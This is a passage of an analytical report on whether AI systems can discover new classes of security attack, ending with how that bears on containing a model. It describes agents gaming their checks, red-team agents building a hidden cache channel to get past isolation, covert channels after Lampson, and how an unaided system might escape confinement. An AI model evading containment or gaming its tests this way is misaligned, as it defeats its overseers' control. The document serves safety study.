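Researchers at Calif found two flaws in PHP in August, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). They worked through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. PHP runs on nearly 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an attacker take over a server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that when the patches came out on 21 October, some owners took their sites offline until they could install them. Researchers at the security company Wiz called the flaws arguably among the most severe in software history.

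A flaw's severity depends largely on how many people use the software and what an attacker gains, so a very severe flaw can belong to a very old class. The official response suggests that these flaws belonged to one. Governments told companies to patch PHP, which is what a new instance of an old class requires, but didn't tell the makers of other languages to re-examine their designs. However, Wiz said that exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", so the exploit may have been a new combination of steps.

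Reports differ on the age of the flaws and on how much of the work AI did. Sabin writes that both flaws were decades old and that OpenAI drew attention to its model's part in finding one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes "a two-year-old bug that stumped human developers", which researchers using AI turned into working exploits in two weeks. Both reports could be right if developers noticed a fault two years ago but didn't see how to attack it. The discovery would then resemble the one that followed the csh bug, but with a much shorter delay.

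In November Calif reported a series of flaws in Java that it had found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) notes that 90% of Fortune 500 companies use the language, and that the US government's cybersecurity agency urged companies to update every system running it. The article doesn't say what class the flaws belong to, or how much time or money it took to find them. The agency's advice suggests that they are new instances of known classes, but this is weak evidence, because a government would probably also recommend an available patch if the class were new.

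### A possible new technique

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes a test that gives a model 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. The vulnerabilities are already public and patched, and the model has to write exploits for the old versions. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases.

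For one flaw, the published human exploits worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, had discussed exactly the idea behind the model's exploit in private with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee wrote that the model had no public information about this technique to draw on.

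This find is the best candidate for a new technique. Nobody had published it, but at least two experts had thought of it and given up. The model seems to have reached the idea independently and then carried it out. It did not have to find the flaw, and the technique broke no assumption that defenders still held.

### More capable, but in familiar ways

The best-known figures for Mythos Preview measure how well it exploits flaws already discovered. Carlini and colleagues asked it and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, to write exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a successful exploit would not necessarily take over a user's computer.

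An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), confirmed the improvement. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already searched.

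The Firefox total calls for similar caution. Mozilla reported 271 vulnerabilities, but the official security notice credits only three numbered entries to Claude. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* takes this as a sign that many were minor. However, Mozilla found no category of vulnerability that people can discover and the model can't, so the model's range seems to match that of human experts, even for flaws that are hard to check automatically.

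In September, Google compared flaws found with AI to other flaws. The AI-found flaws were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). This is a difference in consequences, and flaws of several old classes, including buffer overflows and SQL injection, can have the same consequence. The difference may partly reflect what people ask for. Searchlight Cyber, for instance, told its model to look for flaws that allow this.

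Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in November that AI-assisted attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel. This fits the other evidence, though it is weak evidence of what the models could do. AI has made public methods cheaper to use, so attackers have even less reason to look for new ones than in 2022, when Stone complained that they had little.

### Researchers looked for flaws they could check

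Carlini and colleagues gave four reasons for concentrating on memory errors. The errors are easy to check, the team had long experience with them, and the most important software uses languages that allow them. People have also already found the easy ones in that software, so the rest are a good test of ability. The checking tool made a great difference. The team sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, and every one described a real bug.

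Bajaj and colleagues narrowed the search further. They told their agents which part of Apple's operating system to examine and which known kind of bug to look for. Each suspected flaw was then tested on a version of the system that detects memory errors. Their general method includes a step for choosing the most relevant classes of bug before the search begins, so an agent working this way can find many bugs, but only of the kinds already chosen.

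A check of this sort would have missed several of the historical discoveries, including SQL injection, which doesn't cause memory errors. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their nearly perfect way of confirming bugs doesn't work for logic bugs. They also asked each copy of Mythos Preview to focus on a different file, to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. This is a sensible way to find many bugs, but it may make it harder to notice a problem that arises between two programs, as request smuggling did.

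Most of the findings were also still secret when the researchers wrote about them. In April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were unpatched, and Anthropic withheld the details. By October, Bajaj and colleagues had found about 200 distinct crashes in Linux. Just over 20 of these had official vulnerability numbers, and the team was still reporting the rest.

A new class could be among the unpublished findings. It probably isn't among those Anthropic had in April, because Carlini and colleagues had access to them and still called the exploitation techniques well understood, but this is less certain for later findings. A new class can take longer to fix than an ordinary bug, since many companies may have to change their products at once. If disclosure took seven months, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, a class that an AI system discovered in June 2026 would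 not become public until January 2027.

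## Whether AI systems can originate a new technique

Most of the AI searches described so far were for flaws. Kettle (2026), in *Can AI do novel security research*, asked whether an AI system could also invent new methods of attack. Critics were likely to dispute whether the system's ideas were original, so he chose request smuggling, which he had revived at PortSwigger in 2019. After four years of research on the subject, he expected to be able to recognise any idea that somebody had already published.

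### Thirty thousand candidate ideas

Kettle modelled his system, the HTTP Terminator, on his own way of working. It generates possible techniques, tries them on live websites, works out what an attacker could do with the ones that succeed, and uses each success as a starting point for generating more.

At first he simply asked a language model for new techniques, and nearly everything it produced was already known. Many suggestions looked as if they came from his own published research. The best were obscure enough that a newcomer might have thought them original, which is a good reason for caution when someone from outside a field reports that an AI system has had a new idea.

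He got better results by giving the model technical specifications a few sentences at a time. According to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research* (2026), the system read 138 specifications in 15,000 fragments and generated 30,000 candidate techniques. It tried these on about 30,000 websites whose owners had authorised testing and found roughly 700 (about 2%) vulnerable, including government sites and several banks. While demonstrating one flaw, the system accidentally stole a bank's live access key.

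The most productive technique came from a sentence about a format that servers use in some responses. Kettle says he would never have paid it much attention. He thought the model's plan for using it made a lot of sense, but when tested, the plan did not work on any site. A simpler version worked on more than 200 sites, which ran several makes of server.

In a smaller experiment, the system proposed and tested 16 ways to make one step of the attack more reliable. Only one worked, but it eliminated the unreliability on one broad type of server. These discoveries are new techniques within a known class of attack. Kettle built the system and set its goal, but he did not choose among the ideas.

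### Reinventing an unpublished technique

Kettle also asked the best models then available to invent a technique that he had invented but never published, so memory could hardly help them. The technique detects when one server alters a request before passing it on to another.

| What the models received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A general question | 0% |
| A narrower question that also ruled out one poor answer | 5% |
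| A related idea as inspiration | 0% |
| A related idea as inspiration, with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The related idea had led Kettle himself to the technique. It combined a general principle, that a fixed limit can be used to measure something, with a detail about timing. The earlier models kept returning to the timing and missed the principle.

Kettle does not say how many attempts each percentage is based on, so the fall from 5% to 0% may be chance. If he made 20 attempts each time, a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 about 36% of the time. The rise to 30% is harder to dismiss as chance, but it would also be more convincing if he reported the number of attempts.

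A success rate of 30% is high for a search that is easy to repeat. Ten independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). But Kettle already knew the right answer, whereas in a real search somebody would have to recognise the good idea among the other attempts.

### Shared-Parser Confusion

Recognition mattered a great deal in the study's most important discovery. A browser's request and a website's response have a similar format, so programmers often use the same code, called a parser, to interpret both. Some rules in the specifications apply only to responses.

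Kettle had the system suggest explanations for its successes, mainly to help it generate more smuggling techniques. One explanation included the point that a parser shared between requests and responses would apply a rule for responses to requests as well. On only some runs, the system also generated the broader idea that a request could exploit any feature meant for processing responses. Kettle named this Shared-Parser Confusion. It violates the assumption that only a response can reach the code written for responses.

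Kettle saw how far the idea might extend, searched for earlier work and validated the idea. He writes of himself and the system, "Neither of us would have discovered it alone." The idea also explained why he had previously seen servers act on information that was in a request but belongs only in a response. Like the people who saw the csh crash, he had noticed the effect without drawing the general conclusion.

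PortSwigger calls Shared-Parser Confusion a "genuinely new class of vulnerability". The closest earlier work Kettle found was researcher Orange Tsai's attack on the Apache web server. Kettle considers the overlap partial because Tsai did not extend the idea to other servers.

Under the definition used here, the case for Shared-Parser Confusion as a new class is good but incomplete. Its failed assumption differs from the one behind request smuggling, that all machines along a path agree on where each request ends. A programmer could fix every disagreement about length and still let requests reach code meant for responses. However, the successful attacks that led to the idea were themselves request smuggling, and Kettle's usual remedy, a newer version of HTTP between the machines, should stop them. He expects Shared-Parser Confusion to produce many other notable attacks over the coming years.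 If some of them work where that remedy is in place, it will clearly be a new class. For now, it is the strongest candidate that an AI system has helped to find.

### How others received the study

Other specialists mostly accepted that the work was original and stressed the human contribution. *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), from the security training company PentesterLab, called the work probably the most interesting look so far at what AI-assisted security research could become. It described the web findings as good but the method as the bigger lesson, and did not discuss whether Shared-Parser Confusion was a new class. It also mentions a team at the security company elttam that found models much more useful after a person had identified a promising direction than when the models had to find subtle bugs on their own.

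Wilson (2026), in *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs*, also called the research genuinely novel, but warned listeners not to expect such results from a single request to a model. His view is not fully independent, because the podcast company he works for had carried a PortSwigger-sponsored interview about the same research in May (Wilson (2026), in *James Kettle built an AI hacker*).

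In *Can AI invent new attack techniques*, a post on PortSwigger's blog, Hughes (2026) says the strongest results came when Kettle stepped back in to decide which discoveries to pursue. PortSwigger sells security testing software, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that experts and AI work best together, and the post goes on to explain how the work influenced one of its products. But Kettle's own evidence supports the claim. When he let the system follow up its discoveries alone, the new smuggling techniques it produced led to only a few small findings. It made small connections well but struggled with larger ones that he could see.

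The security consultancy TrustedSec is more sceptical. Its *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* argues that fear of AI using new attack classes is mostly misplaced in the near term. TrustedSec expects the practical advantage to come from cheap persistence with attacks people already understand. Most of what Kettle's system did fits that description. But persistence also produced the material for the system's one broad idea, so persistence and originality are less separate than TrustedSec suggests.

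### New attacks on ciphers

Kettle was a leading expert on the attack he was automating. Anthropic's researchers had much less expertise when they used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two main results, each of which cost about $100,000 in computing.

The first is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack, but they had not determined whether HAWK's mathematics contained one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours.

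One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible. A second copy later found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The human supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the project.

For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July. Doubling the key size would restore the intended strength but remove much of the reason for using HAWK. Since the attack does not apply to the other schemes in the competition, it is best described as a new technique against one design rather than a new class of attack.

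The second result improves an existing attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full version of the cipher studied here scrambles a message in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety the remaining rounds provide. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster by finding a way to recognise a useful intermediate value without first guessing one of 256 possibilities. The attack still cannot be carried out in practice, because the victim would have to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker.

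The model's early runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher had to tell it several times to keep looking for something original and not to switch to an easier target. It produced the main idea three days after the last of those messages.

Anthropic has also announced several smaller or less complete results, and other disclosures followed in the autumn.

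| Target | Kind of result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | New attack on the full scheme | Larger keys needed for the same strength |
| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | Improvement to a known attack | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Practical attack on a weakened cipher | Runs in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent, 6 of 32 rounds | Practical attack on a weakened cipher | Earlier attacks were impractical |
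| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | Improvements to known attacks | Less than ten times better |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | One theoretical attack and three papers supporting security | No immediate threat |
| Some cryptography used on the internet | Undisclosed weaknesses | Not yet public |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November, reporting results found by an internal research version of Claude. One paper gives new methods that a future quantum computer could use against the two standards, but they would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of the family of mathematical problems behind the standards.

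In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) quotes the creators of a new cryptanalysis benchmark, who expect AI attacks on ciphers to match the published state of the art soon and exceed it in places. He considered the results early but "definitely something to watch".

The last row of the table may be the most important. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and said that they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that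 encryption was not about to collapse suddenly, although the companies still recommended moving to the newer standards faster.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether these weaknesses involve a new technique or a new attack class. The NSA advised moving immediately to different cryptography. That looks more like a response to a failed assumption than to an ordinary bug, but the government already wanted organisations to do this because of quantum computers. It is also unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

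### A new construction in mathematics

Mathematics provides better evidence of original thinking, because proofs are public and specialists can compare them with earlier work. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

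The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value the other should have. It is easy to tell whether all the clues can hold at once. But in 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the clues can hold from puzzles in which hardly any can. Proving this requires a way to convert problems already known to be hard into such puzzles. Experts had looked for one for more than twenty years.

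Moshkovitz's judgement is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems only recombine what people have written. The work probably took more technical invention than any of the attack classes described earlier, most of which needed a fairly small step. But Khot had already asked the question, and mathematicians had agreed for years that it was worth answering.

The Jacobian conjecture is a closer comparison in one respect. The conjecture was that any polynomial formula meeting a certain condition can be reversed by another polynomial formula. In July Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample. An AI system had therefore shown that something many experts hoped was true was false, as people also do when they discover a new attack class. But mathematicians had already written the conjecture down and labelled it unproved, whereas the programmers who passed a user's words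 to a printing routine as a template had not listed the safety of doing so as an unproved assumption.

### Checking an answer and choosing a question

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Applied to security, this is the most serious objection to the second premise. A model can practise writing exploits and improve because a computer can check whether they work, but no computer can check whether an assumption is worth questioning.

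Much of the evidence fits this view. The Unique Games proof and the attack on HAWK both answered precise questions that people had posed. An answer also takes far longer to check when nobody can run it. The HAWK attack recovers real keys, so it was fairly easy to confirm, whereas two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result that the model had found in a week. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to pick subjects where automated testing is extremely difficult.

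The objection is weaker than it first appears, because a search can try a great many assumptions and see which ones lead to a working attack, without judging them in advance. All eleven historical classes dated earlier in this report produced a result that a fairly simple test could confirm, such as a recovered key, a stolen message or a command that ran when it should not have. Kettle's system searched this way, sending an ordinary request alongside each candidate and looking for any change in the response, so it could detect kinds of smuggling that he did not know existed.

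But somebody still has to decide what counts as success. Kettle's test checked only for interference between requests until a bug in his own code happened to expose a memory leak on one site. He then added a broader check for strange responses, and the changes that followed led to a zero-day in another web product and to signs of a second possible new attack class, which he has not managed to exploit. He analysed each discovery and supervised each change himself. Even the narrower checks needed care, because the agents at first found ways to pass some of them without carrying out the attack.

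A test can also reject a good idea. Fogh's experiment on Meltdown gave the wrong answer, so a system that dropped every idea after one failure would have dropped Meltdown. People also sometimes disagree about whether a result counts as a success. Microsoft said SQL injection was not a problem, and an automatic test based on the database's manual would have given the same result.

The second premise therefore looks well supported for new techniques, and likely for new classes whose effects a broad test would detect. It is less certain for classes that depend on someone first deciding that accepted behaviour is dangerous. Kettle's experiment is the best evidence on that point, but it used models from before autumn 2026.

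A model's training may create another obstacle, because the model learns from people which assumptions are safe and which problems are hopeless. This seems to have happened in the early AES runs, though the obstacle was not very hard to overcome. The researchers who got the model past it were not experts in cryptography, and their messages contained no cryptographic ideas apart from the choice of target.

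## Whether a superhuman system would find a new class and use it

A system that can make the conceptual step still needs a reason to look for a new attack class and a way to test what it finds. The third premise covers both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that a superhuman system would succeed, and by means nobody could have listed beforehand.

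### The argument from rich domains

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. His example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. The term refers to prediction, so a physical barrier might still hold such an agent.

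How well people can predict a smarter agent depends on the domain it acts in. *rich domain*, a companion page on the reference website Arbital, gives two conditions for a rich domain: the possible strategies are too many and too irregular for people to search, and the known rules don't let people put firm limits on what could happen. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. A real game between real players is much richer. *real is rich* lists ways to win a chess match without playing better chess, from bribing the opponent with candy to making badly designed circuits work as a radio.

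The page on *strong uncontainability* describes a more extreme kind of surprise, in which an agent can win with a plan that its opponent would have dismissed even after seeing it. Somebody from the 10th century who wanted to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through it. If shown the plans for an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because it depends on a relationship between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew.

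Computers fit the definition of a rich domain fairly well, because they have far too many states to check and their manuals omit much of what the hardware does. The history of Meltdown includes a mild version of the air conditioner example, since Gruss, who was as well placed as almost anyone to judge Fogh's idea, at first dismissed it. Fogh needed only a different view of what was plausible, not superhuman ability.

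Yudkowsky allows for this, since an agent that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they search badly. One of his pages describes a program that was evolving a clock circuit design and produced a radio. Kettle's system did something similar when it built its most productive technique from a sentence he would have skipped.

The pages also give reasons for doubt. Where people know the rules of a domain well, they can set limits that hold against any intelligence. For example, no intelligence can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. The seL4 proofs are the nearest equivalent in computing. *real is rich* suggests giving nearly any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, but it uses that number to make a vague claim precise, and no calculation supports it.

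In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, took the argument to a wider audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", as quoted in Quirk's mostly favourable review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* They compare controlling it to computer security, because an intelligent system might find a way around any constraint engineers place on it. Quirk doubts that they have shown an AI would be creative enough to invent such options. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects instead that intelligence is not the same as power. The AI in the book's fictional scenario gets past one obstacle after another, and people could have made many of those obstacles harder to overcome.

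The new techniques that AI systems produced in 2026 partly answer Quirk. Kraus's objection matters more for the third premise. The argument from rich domains makes it likely that unexpected options exist, but it doesn't show that a system would need one. Most of the suggested ways to win at chess, such as bribery, drugs and secretly moving the pieces, are very old.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier had a similar expectation. In *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2019), he predicted that developers would eventually use AI to find and fix flaws before releasing their software, perhaps within a decade or so. After that, people would "just have to worry about whatever new and more advanced attack techniques" AI systems devised. The essay ends there, and Schneier offers no argument for this last prediction. He expects the new techniques to matter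 once the old flaws are gone, but many of them remain as of late 2026.

### Some discoveries need instruments

Bell's researcher needed an oscilloscope, and Kim and colleagues needed a heated chamber full of memory modules. A system that can only read and write text has neither. TechRadar's August 2026 opinion piece *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* argues that hardware vulnerabilities still demand specialist expertise. The need for expertise is probably a weaker barrier than the need for equipment, since the people who supervised the attack on HAWK were not experts in that branch of cryptography.

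However, a computer can measure a lot about itself. iPhones give ordinary apps only system-wide statistics, such as total memory use, on the assumption that totals are safe to share. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a system called SCAgent. A language model read the documentation and suggested places where information might leak. The system then checked each suggestion, partly by measuring whether the supposed leak could be used to distinguish one activity from another, and fed the failures back to the model.

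Xu and colleagues found 39 previously unreported sources of leakage. Even without the sources already known, an app with no special permissions could identify with 95% accuracy which of 100 other apps was in use. These sources are new instances of a known class. Finding them required real phones but no laboratory equipment. The researchers left out power use and radio emissions, which would require different measurements and checks.

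A system can also use measurements that other people have published, as Seaborn and Dullien did with Rowhammer, or ask a person to take new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need fewer experiments because it would use simulations and learn more from existing observations. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research. But a simulation helps only if it includes the relevant effect, and a simulation of a memory chip based on its specification would never have shown Rowhammer. The objection still holds for physical effects that nobody has measured and that a computer can't detect in its own hardware.

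### A system may know too little about its target

Attacks on hardware can depend on small details. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the same memory module produced far more errors in one computer than in another. A system trying to attack a machine it can't inspect might not know the machine's processor, memory or software version.

A superhuman system could try to find a new attack class by experiment. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that investigates a processor by observing what it does, without seeing its design. The agents had to identify security-relevant properties of several processors that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Earlier tools had already automated parts of this work. Revizor, for example, looks for processors that leak more information during speculative execution than a stated contract allows.

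Software may be easier to study than hardware. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Schneier expects that AI systems will soon be able to find flaws by analysing a copy of a finished product, without its source code. He thinks programs that an AI writes for a single user or organisation will be harder to attack from outside, because attackers generally won't have a copy.

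Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to using a new attack class than to discovering one. An attack class breaks an assumption that many products share, so a researcher can discover it on whichever product is convenient. Horn didn't need to know anything about a particular victim's computer to find Spectre. An attacker with a particular target does need such details, and the experiments that would reveal them may alert the target's owner.

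### Known classes usually suffice

Stone complained that attackers had no need to invest in novel methods. The same applies to AI systems, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found nothing novel in AI-assisted attacks so far. Old classes also still produce new attacks long after defenders learn about them. In September 2026, more than eight years after Spectre became public, the research group VUSec disclosed another attack of the same kind that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attack targets the compilers that browsers and operating systems use to translate programs while they run. In October, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reported that when OpenAI asked test agents to get around the isolation between them, the agents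 used a kind of channel already described in published research.

A system that is only trying to complete a task will probably use the first attack that works. This is a good reason to expect most attacks to come from known classes, provided at least one of those classes still works. Attackers developed code reuse after a defence made it harder to run their own code, and a system facing unusually thorough defences would have a similar reason to look for a new class.

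A superhuman system might not look for new flaws in software, though. In a 2026 essay, Schneier predicts that attackers who run out of ordinary flaws will move "up the stack". Some will deceive users or steal passwords, which are old methods. Others will look for loopholes, which are things a system allows but its designers never anticipated. Exploiting a loophole could well be a new attack class, because it relies on an assumption the designers got wrong.

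A search can also find a new attack class when nobody needs one. Security researchers earn money and reputation from original work, and Kettle built his system to look for it.

### Defenders can run the same search first

Companies are already using their best models to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI said in November that its cybersecurity model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel. About a third were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

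A discovery Anthropic announced on 30 November supports this objection more directly. An unreleased model found a critical flaw in EDK II, the basis of the start-up software on most of the world's servers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that the flaw had survived 18 years of revisions, audits and automated tests. Google's AI found it independently. If separate AI searches often find the same flaws, defenders who search first can remove much of what an attacker would have found.

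They also have to install the fixes, which will take months for this flaw. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a set of mathematical models from CSET, Lohn and Jackson (2022) assume that half of affected systems receive an available patch within about 100 days. On their curve, about 8% still lack it after a year. Schneier points out that some devices can't receive patches at all. Installing fixes for a new class would probably take even longer.

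Similar searches can also miss the same attacks. If the defender's model and the attacker's model have learned the same mistaken assumption from people, the error may go unnoticed until one of them happens to run a broader test. Using unreleased models gives developers a head start over outside attackers, but this doesn't help if the unreleased model is itself the potential attacker.

### A simple model of the discovery rate

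A short calculation shows how much extra effort might matter. Suppose people discover five new attack classes a decade. That is somewhat more than the one every three years in the dated list, which is incomplete. If discoveries happen at random at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is

1 − e<sup>−*λ*</sup>

With *λ* = 0.5, this is about 39%.

Suppose AI systems increase the effort tenfold. If discoveries increase in proportion, *λ* becomes 5 and the chance rises to about 99%. But searchers may increasingly repeat each other's work. If discoveries grow only with the square root of effort, *λ* becomes 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, and the chance is about 79%.

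These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how the discovery of attack classes responds to effort, but there are some figures for individual vulnerabilities. Lohn and Jackson use a formula in which the rate of discovery after *n* attempts is

*R* = *C n*<sup>−*α*</sup>

where *C* is the initial rate and *α* measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. For people taking part in a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, *α* was about 0.4. By that formula, ten times as many attempts in a fresh search would find about four times as many flaws (10<sup>0.6</sup>). An *α* of 0.5 would give the square-root case, so the square root is slightly pessimistic compared with the bug bounty figure.

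For a simple kind of automated testing, *α* was between 2 and 4. When *α* is above 1, a search soon finds nearly everything it ever will, however fast it runs. Lohn and Jackson associate a low *α* with creativity. The same must be true of attack classes, since a system that only repeated known ideas would find no new classes even with a thousand times the effort. The calculation therefore assumes the second premise.

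It also assumes that the supply of undiscovered classes stays the same. If there are fewer left to find, and the rate falls in proportion, the chances of at least one discovery in a year are lower:

| Remaining supply | Human effort | Tenfold effort, proportional output | Tenfold effort, square-root output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 39% | 99% | 79% |
| Half as large | 22% | 92% | 55% |
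| One-tenth as large | 5% | 39% | 15% |

In the last row, even the most favourable assumption about effort only brings the chance back to the original human rate.

A faster search also uses up a fixed supply sooner. Suppose ten classes remain, all equally hard to find, and people would at first find them at a rate of five a decade. If ten times the effort made discovery ten times faster, the chance of finding at least one class would be 99% in the first year, about 42% in the fifth and about 4% in the tenth. New technology would slow this decline by adding classes.

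### Research and unaided use

The calculation applies to a research programme, in which people supply the computers, permission and reason to search. The third premise is easy to satisfy there. People helped with the attack on HAWK, for example, in several ways. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview did most of the work while people provided direction and checked the results. Recovering a key then took about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The researchers had also chosen the target and paid for the computing, and nothing bad happened when an attempt failed.

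A system acting unaided and under constraint would have to do all this itself. It would have to decide that a new class was worth the effort and obtain enough computing time without anyone noticing. If it had no copy of its target to test ideas on, it would have to experiment on the target itself, where a failed attempt might crash the machine or set off an alarm. A system working in secret might not get a second attempt, whereas Fogh could publish his negative result and leave others to continue.

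A correct idea still has to become a working exploit. That typically took BUSBY's specialists about three weeks, usually with well-known methods and no need to hide. A much faster system might do it in hours, but it would still need details of the target that it might not have.

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system discovering a new attack class and using it without help. Even Kettle's system, the closest so far, relied on his supervision and judgement. The evidence that AI can discover new classes in research is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a confined system could discover and use one unaided.

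But a system could also use a class that somebody else had discovered. An AI model that helps researchers look for new classes, or can read their files, might learn of one months before most defenders do, as a few people did with Spectre and Meltdown. It would then only need to make the attack work.

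## What unknown attack classes mean for containing a model

A model that knew of a new attack class would still have to escape its developer's containment. The fourth premise is that a new class would defeat defences people now rely on, and containment is one of them. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem for more than fifty years.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files. It is harder to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner, and the customer will usually see no sign of a leak. Lampson listed several ways the data could leak. Some were obvious, such as writing to a file that the program's owner can read. Others used parts of the system that were not meant for communication.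 For example, the program could vary how heavily it used the computer, and another program could observe the effect on performance.

Such a channel works even if it is very noisy. Suppose the receiver reads each binary digit correctly with probability *p*. By a standard result in information theory, each signal then carries at most

1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

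bits of information. If *p* is 0.51, barely better than guessing, this comes to about 0.0003, so a reliable message needs roughly 3,500 signals for each digit. That is slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero.

Butler Lampson called a channel that nobody intended for communication a covert channel. He thought the number of possible leaks in an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so its designers could block them one by one if they first listed them all. But he doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system, and his own examples were only the ones he had been able to think of. A new attack class could be a channel missing from the designers' list.

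Lampson's rule of total isolation, under which a confined program never calls any other program, does not require a list of possible leaks. He rejected it as impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. His more usable rule was that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it.

Containing an AI model is also difficult because people want to read its answers and often want it to use other software. A developer who blocked those channels would contain the model well but make it useless.

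### An accidental radio and a flaw in a strong barrier

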